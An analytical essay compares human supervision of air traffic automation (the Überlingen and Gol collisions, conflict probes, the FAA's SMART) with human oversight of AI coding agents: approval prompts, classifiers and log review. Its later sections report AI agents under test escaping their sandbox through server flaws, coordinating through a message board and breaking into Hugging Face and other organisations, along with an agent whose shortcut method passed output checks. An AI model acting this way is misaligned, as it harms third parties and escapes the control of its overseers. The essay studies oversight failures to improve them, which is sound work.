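Shorrock and Straeter expected future failures to be less obvious, with systems that keep running on bad data instead of stopping. The system already did this occasionally by swapping the labels of two aircraft in the same sector, and a controller might find out only when the wrong pilot appeared to follow an instruction. When a screen goes blank, the controller at least knows to stop trusting it. Engineers had a related difficulty, because they received a stream of warnings about faults that the system usually corrected by itself.

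Returning to the automation also took work. After the flight-data system fails, the computer has to catch up with everything people did by hand. One centre may need to cut traffic again, below the level controllers had been managing manually, and may not fully recover until late at night.

Despite all this, the controllers said no loss of separation had resulted from a system failure. Shorrock and Straeter call this significant but no guarantee for the future. It is good evidence that people can recover from a failure they notice at once, in traffic they were already directing, but little evidence about whether a supervisor with three times the traffic and no practice could do the same. Subotic, Schuster and colleagues (2014), in *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control*, later proposed a way to quantify the context of a recovery, which would at least let a centre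 compare its preparation for different failures.

### When an AI agent hands back the work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rule for handing control back to the user. If the action classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user has to approve or refuse its actions as they come up.

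Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database and goes to a meeting. The agent copies most of the records and switches part of the website over. Then it tries to delete the old database, and the classifier blocks the command. It tries to empty the database and then to overwrite it, and the classifier blocks those commands too. The developer comes back to an approval prompt for a fourth command.

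Approving the agent's next command might destroy the only copy of some records, but refusing it leaves the website split between two databases. To choose well, the developer has to know which records the agent has copied and whether anyone has checked the copies. The command does not include this information, so the developer has to find it in a log they were not following. That log could run to hundreds of steps, because an agent can work for hours on a large task.

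The developer usually has time to read the log because the agent waits for an answer, whereas a controller's aircraft keep flying. NASA's controllers risked acting too late, while the developer is more likely to approve too quickly. But the developer may also have to hurry if a half-finished change has left customers with a broken website.

The two triggers catch different problems. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless command in 100 at random (an invented figure). The chance that it would block any three particular harmless commands in a row is then one in a million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous, or that the classifier keeps misjudging this kind of task. But false alarms alone would produce about twenty blocks in 2,000 commands, so a long session could end in a hand-back even if nothing had gone wrong.

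The rule counts only the commands that the classifier blocks. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If an agent tried three such commands and the classifier's mistakes were independent, the classifier would block all three only about 70% of the time. Otherwise, at least one would run before the rule took effect. The mistakes are probably not independent, because an agent that fails with one command is likely to try a similar one, which the classifier is likely to classify the same way. But no version of this rule can help with a dangerous command that the classifier labels safe. The flight with the broken data link was the same kind of problem, since nothing marked it as an exception.

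When the rule does take effect, it gives the decision to the weaker checker. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Dangerous commands are also much more common than usual in a run of blocked commands. On these numbers, it would be safer for the agent to stop than to ask.

Anthropic's catch rates may not apply here, however, because the testers saw a dangerous command among ordinary prompts, with nothing to suggest that it was special. A developer who knows that the classifier has just blocked three commands in a row has a reason to look harder, as Venda and Lomov's operators did when they expected a failure. Developers also know things that a classifier can't read from a command, such as whether the old database is a backup that nobody needs. If the classifier keeps blocking a harmless task because it lacks this information, only a person can resolve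 the problem. The catch rates don't show which effect is stronger after a hand-back.

Developers will get little practice with hand-backs. Gusto, a company that uses the classifier, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, according to Anthropic, so sessions with three in a row must be rarer. Developers may also have stopped writing this kind of code by hand.

Problems can also arise when control returns to the automation. A developer who takes over may repair the database by hand and then let the agent continue. The agent's record of the task is then out of date, unless the agent checks the database again or the developer explains what changed. The control centres handled the equivalent problem by reducing traffic until the computer had caught up. A developer can similarly start a new session with a description of the current state, but has to remember to do it.

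For high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. This keeps the developer informed from the beginning, so there is less to reconstruct if something goes wrong. But the developer again has to review a long series of prompts, which the testers did badly.

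## Use in practice: how controllers and developers share decisions with software

In the trials, researchers decided how to divide tasks between the software and the person, but in daily work people make some of these decisions themselves. A controller can check a warning at once or finish something else first, and a developer can tell an agent to stop asking for permission. Evidence from practice is messier than evidence from an experiment because nobody holds the traffic or the task constant, but it covers choices that the trials did not allow.

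### Conflict probes and alerts

Controllers have long worked with software that finds conflicts between aircraft and leaves controllers to resolve them. One such tool is the ground-based conflict alert. Another, the conflict probe, looks further ahead, using flight plans and the instructions controllers have typed in to list pairs of aircraft that may come too close within about the next 20 minutes.

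Both tools raise false alarms. In 2009 the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues used records of 495 conflict alerts from American en route centres to check whether false alarms lead controllers to ignore alerts. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored more of the true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

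That habit probably explains why the false alarms did so little harm. These controllers were separating the traffic themselves, so an alert mostly confirmed what they had already seen. Supervisors of automated separation would need the alert for conflicts they had not seen. False alarms were also a smaller share of alerts here, one in two, than in the National Research Council's example, where only about one alarm in 60 was genuine.

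Swedish researchers looked more closely at controllers' habits after incidents in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft lost separation or controllers noticed a conflict so late that they had to act fast. In *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 12 controllers with 9 to 38 years of experience during their competence checks. The researchers call this a field experiment, but the controllers handled simulated traffic at replicas of their normal working positions, with staff speaking as the pilots.

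The conflict probe had two main displays. One was a small window that plotted each predicted conflict by how soon it would happen and how close the aircraft would come. The other drew an aircraft's route across the radar picture and coloured the stretch where the software predicted a conflict. Some controllers also chose to have the software put red dots on the aircraft in conflict.

The controllers' use of these displays varied by sector. Those handling traffic that passed overhead looked at the drawn routes 115 times per recording on average. Those handling climbs and descents looked at them 9 times and did not use the conflict window at all. Lundberg's team does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that software predicts climbing aircraft less accurately, as it did in the NASA trials, so its warnings are less useful there. If so, the controllers were right to rely on their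 own judgment, but they had the least help with the most difficult traffic.

The six controllers with overflying traffic also worked in different ways. Some went straight from the conflict window to the drawn route and assessed the conflict within seconds. Others scanned the radar in their own order and occasionally checked the window. One controller kept scanning for 48 seconds before looking at a new warning, which did no harm because the conflict was about 15 minutes away. Another opened a display that showed two conflicts, but the eye tracker recorded glances along only one of them. This controller examined the second conflict nearly two minutes later, about 20 seconds before the conflict window listed it.

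Lundberg and colleagues point out that every glance takes time, so a busy controller cannot always examine each warning and also keep up an independent scan. False warnings take time too. In their example, the software flags two aircraft at the same height because it has not allowed for one flying more slowly. Nobody had specified in detail whether the warnings or the scan should come first, so each controller found a compromise. Controllers who follow the warnings find conflicts early but only those the software detects, while controllers who scan for themselves can catch what it misses but may get to an urgent warning late. The researchers thought a delay like the 48 seconds could lead to a loss of separation if the conflict were only a few minutes away. Eight episodes from five people under assessment are too few to show which habit is safer.

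### SMART: advice for traffic managers

Conflict probes help controllers separate aircraft, while SMART, the FAA's new system, helps traffic managers balance the number of flights against what airports and sectors can handle, often hours ahead. The FAA began using it on 21 September 2026 for the three main airports around Washington, under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The software draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

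The early results come from organisations with a stake in the system. The FAA's chief technology officer told Hurt that SMART's suggestions had rerouted more than 200 flights, saving about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on average. Delta told her that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 suggestions, so reviewers were not accepting everything. Reviewers also have more time to judge a suggestion than a controller with 90 seconds to act, since a new route around a storm can usually wait for a second opinion. But these counts do not show whether reviewers rejected the worst suggestions, or how the accepted ones turned out.

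Controllers had little say in any of this. In WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), their union said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not judge its effect on controllers. A letter of 9 October from Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) cited several sources who said frontline staff had heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. The signatories belong to the opposition and do not name their sources, but the union's statement supports their main point.

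The FAA extended SMART nationwide on 10 November, earlier than planned and 50 days into a 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that airlines and others in the industry had asked to test the tool on more routes. When a member pressed him for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand, he mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project but named no benchmark.

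Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications fault stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. Published reports do not tie SMART to the fault. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats sent a letter citing possible retaliation against FAA employees who had raised safety concerns about the rollout, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment. If the claim is true, it matters more for oversight than the outage does, because a system that relies on staff to reject bad suggestions needs staff who feel free to object.

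In a June 2026 fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls the system a planning layer and says that controllers remain responsible for separation. At the December hearing, the senior Democrat on the House transport committee responded to the FAA's assurances that controllers' work would not change by saying that labour groups were telling him the opposite. Both sides may have a point, because a flight that SMART sends around a storm still passes through some controller's sector. If the forecast is wrong, or too many flights take the same detour, the controllers there have to handle the extra traffic.

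### What users do with approval prompts

Developers who use Claude Code can change the division of work far more freely than controllers can. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts, compared with the 93% it gave in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Unless the company changed how it counts, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain the drop. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have become more used to approving prompts.

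The 97% approval rate cannot show that many users approve by reflex, as Anthropic infers, though they may well do so. If ten prompts in 1,000 ask for something dangerous, a careful reviewer might refuse those ten and another 20 because a different approach would be better. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 at random will probably catch none of the dangerous ones, yet both reviewers approve 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, which is why the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of poor checking than any approval rate.

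The 97% also excludes every command that users exempted in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some kinds of shell command without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up almost all control over shell commands. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off.

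These rules are stronger evidence than the approval rate that case-by-case review had broken down. A user may read a hundred commands and approve them all, but exempting every Python program in advance means the next one runs without review. Skipping the prompts would be reasonable for users who ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Some of them probably did, but Anthropic does not say how many.

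Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, a much higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic attributes this to closer scrutiny, which is probably part of the explanation, because a plan is written in ordinary language before the work starts and users can compare it with what they wanted. But a rejection may often mean only that the user wants a change. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, most of which are routine. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure attention, but it is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever an agent shows them.

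The action classifier is also weakest at judging what users wanted. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user intended, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed change to shared code, and the agent might overwrite the record of earlier versions, which the user had not asked for.

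A person who reads the prompt would know the difference, which is presumably why Anthropic wrote in March that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems and was arguably a step backwards for someone who checked every action carefully. In August the company reported that the classifier matched or beat manual review on every measure. Both statements can be true, since the first is about a careful reviewer and the second about a typical one. The 52 cases can't show whether people or the classifier judge better overall, because Anthropic collected some of them from sessions where an employee had refused the action, and the person automatically counts as correct on those.

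### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions under the two arrangements. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 out of 10 for seriousness. Among flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under the classifier. The classifier also did better at every other level that Anthropic tested.

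This is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, mainly because users chose their own arrangement. Approval prompts were still the default, so the people who switched to the classifier may have differed in skill, caution or the kind of project they worked on. The bias could go either way. Developers who know the settings well may also give clearer instructions, but those who switch to leave the agent alone for hours give it more chances to do damage.

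The flagging could also distort the comparison. As a hypothetical example, the pipeline might flag 1% of sessions under manual approval and 3% under the classifier, perhaps because a blocked command itself makes a flag more likely. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about six of every 10,000 sessions under manual approval and seven of every 10,000 under the classifier, so the classifier would have no advantage. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

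The grading may also make the classifier look better than it is. The grading model had to work out what the user had agreed to, and the classifier makes most of its mistakes on the same question. If both tend to read a vague request as consent, the grader would record some of the harm that the classifier let through as harm the user had asked for. Checking a sample of the grades by hand could reveal this, but Anthropic mentions no such check.

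It is also unclear what "manual approval" covered. About half of command-line users had standing rules by then, so some harmful commands in those sessions may never have produced a prompt. The result can still be used to compare the two settings as people use them, but the 6.3% is a poor measure of how well people review what they see. The same arrangement stopped more harm in this comparison and in the tester experiment, but the comparison adds little to the experiment.

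### How one laboratory checks its agents

Usage figures show what people clicked but little about how they judged the work. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the American research institute Data & Society, examines that judgment through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other agents on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task with defined criteria for success, runs an agent on it without watching it work, and then reviews the output and logs.

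One task used video of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's final figures fell within the accepted range, so it appeared to have passed. When the researchers read through its steps, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, but a different fly could have given a badly wrong answer.

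Approval prompts would have helped little here, because none of the agent's steps was dangerous. The mistake was in the method, and a reviewer had to know how biologists treat such data to recognise it. Checking the output against known results didn't reveal it either. Only reading the log did, and logs get long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east.

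The lead researcher had found a quick way to check the agent's work on another task, in which it had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. Experienced controllers do something similar when they watch the few aircraft that could cause trouble. But the plot does not catch every error. The laboratory's data may pass through both Python, which numbers lists from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks this difference can shift every label by one frame of video, and the plot would still look right.

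Passi and Singh argue that companies have focused on giving users ways to step in, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The fruit fly case supports them, since the researchers could have stopped the agent at any time and had no reason to. But the case comes from a single, unusual team. Its job was to find agents' mistakes, it had reference answers to compare with, and it did not need the result to get on with other work. Developers with a deadline probably read far less of the log.

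### Who chose the division of work, and who bore the cost of an error

The Swedish controllers did not choose the conflict probe, but they decided how closely to follow it. They made every decision about the traffic and remained responsible for detecting conflicts, with or without its help. The FAA and its contractor designed the division of work in SMART, and the controllers' union had no part in the design. Industry demand helped to widen SMART's use. Airlines gain most directly from the saved time and fuel. If a suggestion turns out badly, passengers may face a longer delay and controllers along the new route get a busier sector.

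Developers have more say than controllers, though less than the available settings suggest. Users of Claude Code can write their own rules or switch the checks off. But Garner Health made the classifier the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic did the same in August for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users had already set their own default. Another customer, Gusto, adopted the classifier because tiring prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks altogether.

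Each approval prompt immediately takes a developer's time and breaks their concentration. If the agent deletes a customer database, most of the harm falls on customers and the rest of the company, and such a deletion may never happen. The developer therefore has a reason to check less than the others would like, even when fully attentive. This incentive may explain the growth in standing permissions as well as fatigue does. Air traffic controllers have no equivalent setting that exempts some aircraft from separation work, however tedious they find it.

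Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. A developer could become one if an employer chooses the agent and sets a pace that leaves no time to read its work, and the log then shows that the developer clicked "approve". The biologists, by contrast, set the tasks and decided how much to check, and their own research would have suffered if they had missed the fault. They also read the log themselves after the answer had come out right.

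## Accident and incident reports: aircraft collisions and AI agents acting without permission

Records of everyday use cover very few disasters, whereas accident investigators start from one and trace back who knew what, and when. Two midair collisions are closely relevant to supervision because in both, controllers relied on equipment that had stopped doing part of its job without a clear indication. In 2026, AI companies published their first detailed accounts of agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

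### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died, most of them schoolchildren from the Russian republic of Bashkortostan. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled traffic in that airspace from Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, in 2004. The report draws on flight recorders, radar data and four interviews with the controller on duty.

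Two controllers had started the night shift, and one had gone to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Skyguide's management had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. Technicians rearranging the centre's sectors that night put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed the visual conflict alert from the controllers' screens, and switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The written notices did not spell out that the alert would disappear, and neither controller had read them.

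The controller who stayed was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace when a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen airport. He had to guide it from a second workstation, on another frequency, with the screen set to a different scale. The backup telephone then failed, and he tried seven times to reach the airport.

| Time before the collision | What happened | What the controller knew |
|---|---|---|
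| 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev called Zurich at 36,000 feet, the height at which the Boeing was already flying | Both flights were on his radar screen, but he did not see that their paths would cross |
| About 2 min 30 s | The visual alert would have appeared | Nothing, and he did not know that it was off |
| 2 min 8 s | An alert went off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe | Nothing, because Karlsruhe could not get through by telephone |
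| 43 s | He told the Tupolev to descend | He had now seen the conflict |
| 36 s | The airborne collision avoidance system told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | Nothing, because the system had no link to the ground |
| 32 s | An audible alert sounded in the control room | Nothing, because nobody heard it |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reported their descent | Nothing, because the Airbus called at the same moment |

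For more than three and a half minutes after the Tupolev called, a routine instruction would have kept the two aircraft apart. The BFU thought that one controller could have handled the three aircraft safely, and that regular checks of the radar screen would have revealed the conflict. The controller had the skill, time and authority to act, but nothing prompted him to check the screen. Without the visual alert, it looked the same as it would have with no conflict. The BFU did not conclude that he was counting on the alert, and controllers have to keep aircraft apart whether or not they have one.

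The controller's instruction then conflicted with the airborne system's. The Tupolev's captain followed the controller, although the copilot twice pointed out that the system was ordering a climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed the system, so both aircraft descended. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, the aircraft passed safely if both crews followed the system. The BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if the system had not told the Boeing to descend too. In 2008, NASA researchers saw a similar conflict in simulation, when software and controllers turned aircraft in opposing directions.

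The controller did check whether his instruction had worked. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he assumed the problem was solved and went back to the Airbus. The Tupolev's captain also had some reason for his choice. His airline's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, though another passage forbade manoeuvres that went against the system's orders. The controller had also told him that the other aircraft was on his right, when it was on his left.

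Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow the airborne system whatever a controller tells them, and this is now the international rule. In 2003 it asked the Swiss authorities to always keep at least two controllers on duty and to prepare controllers properly for technical work. In 2004 it asked for conflict alerts that show when they are unavailable, audible alarms that sound until someone acknowledges them, and a way to send the airborne system's instructions to the ground. Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

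### Gol flight 1907, 2006

On 29 September 2006, a Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet collided head-on at 37,000 feet over the Amazon. All 154 people on the airliner died, while the damaged Legacy landed safely. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-8EH PR-GTD, Friday 29 September 2006* records that the Legacy's flight plan had it at 37,000 feet as far as Brasília and at 36,000 feet after that. But controllers had cleared the crew to fly at 37,000 feet and never told them to descend.

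When the jet passed Brasília, the software automatically changed the cleared altitude on the controllers' screens to 36,000 feet, because the flight plan called for it. The new figure looked exactly like one a controller had entered after giving an instruction. For the next seven minutes, the jet's transponder still reported 37,000 feet, so anyone comparing the two altitudes could have seen that they differed.

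Then the transponder stopped replying because the crew had accidentally switched it off without noticing, and the controllers lost the jet's reported height. A military radar supplied an estimate that was correct at first, according to Aviation Safety's *Revisiting The Brazilian Midair*. As the jet flew further away, the radar falsely indicated a descent to 36,000 feet and then lost the jet. SKYbrary's *B738 / E135, en-route, Mato Grosso Brazil, 2006* notes that the controllers assumed the jet had descended and did not confirm it.

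The Zurich controller had lacked a warning, whereas the Brazilian controllers had wrong information that later readings seemed to support. Two years earlier, Shorrock and Straeter had expected this kind of failure, in which a system keeps running on bad data.

Without the transponder, neither the ground alert nor the airborne system could help. The two aircraft stayed on a collision course for about an hour, according to AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008), and controllers could not talk to the jet's crew for most of that time. Controllers could still have moved the airliner to another altitude, but they would have had to doubt what the screen had shown about the jet.

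Investigators disagreed about the display. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because the jet's operator and the 737's manufacturer were American, said that showing requested and cleared altitudes in the same way was "clearly a latent error". According to Flying, the Brazilian authorities replied that controllers had always worked with it. The international controllers' federation thought that CENIPA, the Brazilian investigation agency, had missed an opportunity by not properly addressing the design. *CENIPA Replies* (2009), the agency's letter in AeroSafety World, says that the federation was defending its own profession. In 2007 the NTSB recommended a more noticeable cockpit warning to alert crews when they lose collision avoidance protection.

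CENIPA reasonably raised the federation's interest, and controllers who had used the display for years should have known what it did. But long use without an accident is weak evidence that a display is safe. The automatic change does no harm when someone gives the planned instruction, which happens on nearly every flight, so controllers rarely get a chance to learn that the displayed number can be false.

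### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were supposed to solve the problems themselves but went looking for the answers. They reached the internet through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, then got into Hugging Face's systems using login credentials that people had left exposed online.

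Agents in separate runs also shared what they found by leaving messages on the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, an August 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

Nobody at OpenAI was following these agents step by step. The company relied on monitoring tools and on-call staff, who had several chances to see what was happening:

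- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, which the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, closed the flaw and let cyber tests resume on 7 July.
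- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, another alert led staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

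Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed or did not act on several warnings. The 27 June alert is the most informative because the people who received it correctly identified its source and still let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible explanation is that they took signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working, since its purpose was to see whether agents could hack. Unlike the controller in Zurich, who missed the conflict, OpenAI's staff noticed the activity but misjudged what it meant.

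The company also does not make clear whether those staff could have stopped the run themselves, since its report describes only advice. Under the new rules, people who receive the most serious alerts can end an experiment, and they are expected to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The new rule is probably more important, since alerts had already reached people in June and early July. The scanning that set off the June alert was real, so under the new rule the staff should have paused the run.

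### Two further cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Like OpenAI's tests, these were supposed to keep the agents away from other people's systems.

In June an AI agent also accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Nobody noticed until August, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The second delay was in reporting, because someone already knew about the access but had not yet told the body responsible for the portal.

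### How long it took to notice

| Case | When the trouble began | When responsible staff recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | The Tupolev called at the Boeing's height | 43 seconds before the collision | About 4½ minutes |
| Gol flight 1907 | The jet passed Brasília at the wrong height | Not before the collision | About an hour |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | By 30 July | Up to 4 months |
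| Medicare portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months |

The dates are not perfectly comparable. Anthropic may have known about its cases before it disclosed them, so four months is an upper limit. OpenAI's delay would be 55 days if counted from the internet access in late May, although staff saw parts of the problem during that time.

Some of the difference comes from the events themselves. A collision can't go unnoticed, and it ends the time available to intervene. A break-in leaves the victim's computers running, and an intruder who copies files may leave no visible damage. Controllers also watch traffic as their main job, using a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds in Zurich, while no one was assigned to follow OpenAI's agents as they ran.

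But the agent cases weaken one common explanation for failed oversight, that people have too little time. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, while the NASA controllers had 90 seconds to resolve a sudden conflict. The extra time didn't help because nobody had recognised the danger, and the Brazilian controllers wasted most of an hour for the same reason.

In both the Überlingen collision and the Hugging Face break-in, another organisation noticed the problem before the one responsible for the aircraft or agents did. Karlsruhe's controllers saw the conflict 85 seconds before the Zurich controller gave his instruction, and they telephoned eleven times. Their rules did not let them speak to another centre's aircraft without first coordinating with that centre's controller, whom they could not reach. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, but it did not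 know whose agents were responsible. A neighbouring control centre knows whom to call, but an organisation that finds an unfamiliar agent in its systems may be unable to tell who is running it or who could stop it.

### Who took the blame

Passi and Singh took the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in her analogy the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner in the Atlantic. The idea involves two claims that can be checked separately: that the person had little control over the outcome, and that they were blamed anyway.

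The first claim is only partly true of the Zurich controller. For more than three minutes, he could have prevented the accident with one ordinary instruction. But he did not choose the staffing, and nobody told him that the alert was off. He at first refused to let technicians disconnect the telephones, but agreed when a departing colleague assured him that a backup was available. Three other staff were in the room because of the technical work, including one assigned to support him, but nobody had told him why they were there.

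Accounts differed on who was to blame for the crash. The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent as immediate causes, and Skyguide's management and the unclear international rules as systemic ones. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the investigators had found the controller "to blame", although German law forbids them to assign blame. Taipei Times (2004) said that the investigators did not blame him alone. A man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller in February 2004, three months before the BFU published the systemic causes. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of Skyguide's staff, most of them managers, of negligent homicide.

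The Brazilian case fits Elish's idea better. The courts convicted controllers and the jet's two pilots, but no designer stood trial. CENIPA's report mentioned flaws in the software, according to AIN, but the NTSB noted that the report did not fault the altitude display itself, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The controllers were still at fault for not confirming the jet's altitude, but a designer who displays a planned altitude as if it were an instruction makes that mistake much more likely.

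The Hugging Face case had no obvious person to blame, because nobody had approved the agents' actions. The nearest candidates were the on-call staff of 27 June, whom OpenAI did not name, and press coverage criticised the company. In its report, OpenAI criticises weak security controls and problems in training, and also describes the models' behaviour as "misaligned" and the result of a rare combination of events. Both explanations may be accurate. But blaming a model can be as convenient as blaming an employee if readers stop asking who decided to run hacking tests with reduced safeguards on a network connected to a flawed server. To OpenAI's credit, its account gives enough detail for readers to ask that question.

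Developers who click through approval prompts are more likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over, but the 2026 cases come from unattended tests and don't show how employers or courts would treat such developers.

### What investigations can and cannot establish

Investigators can work out the order in which causes occurred. From the Zurich recordings, the BFU established that the controller's instruction came seven seconds before the airborne system's, and that a call from the Airbus drowned out the Boeing's report. A survey or laboratory experiment could not have shown that sequence. Investigators can also test some alternatives, as EUROCONTROL did by rerunning the encounter in simulation. OpenAI did something similar with its models and found that they were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the set-up it uses for ChatGPT. However, OpenAI was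 testing its own product, whereas the Zurich simulation was run by an organisation outside Skyguide.

Other claims about what would have happened rest on judgement. The BFU believed the visual alert would have caught the controller's attention, which is likely but not certain, because he was busy with a telephone at another desk. OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the agents is also a judgement, and it benefits more from hindsight because the engineers knew what to look for.

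Investigations also can't show how often oversight works, since they begin only after it has failed. If one controller had worked alone every night for five years (the BFU says only that the practice went on for years), about 1,800 nights would have passed without a collision. Neither those nights nor the one collision would be enough to show how safe the practice was. To estimate how often it failed, an investigator would need to count the nights when the lone controller nearly missed something, or when a second controller caught something the first had missed.

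Near-miss reports supply part of that count. Zurich had already had two near misses in the daytime while one controller worked alone, and the regulator had questioned the practice. The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision had also been working alone in 2001, when two of his aircraft lost separation. But some controllers avoided the company's internal reporting scheme because they feared punishment, so it gathered fewer reports than it could have. Records on AI agents are also incomplete. OpenAI's report gives dates for the alerts that preceded the break-in, but not the number of alerts that its staff handled correctly over the same months.

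### Who investigates

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the country where an accident happens must investigate it, with the aim of preventing further accidents. Countries that registered, operated or built the aircraft may take part. Six BFU investigators reached Überlingen the day after the collision, and two more went to Zurich. Representatives from Switzerland, Russia, Bahrain and the United States joined them. Skyguide did not choose the investigators or decide which hours of the night they could examine. After the Gol flight 1907 accident, CENIPA published its report together with the NTSB's dissent, so readers can weigh the argument about the display.

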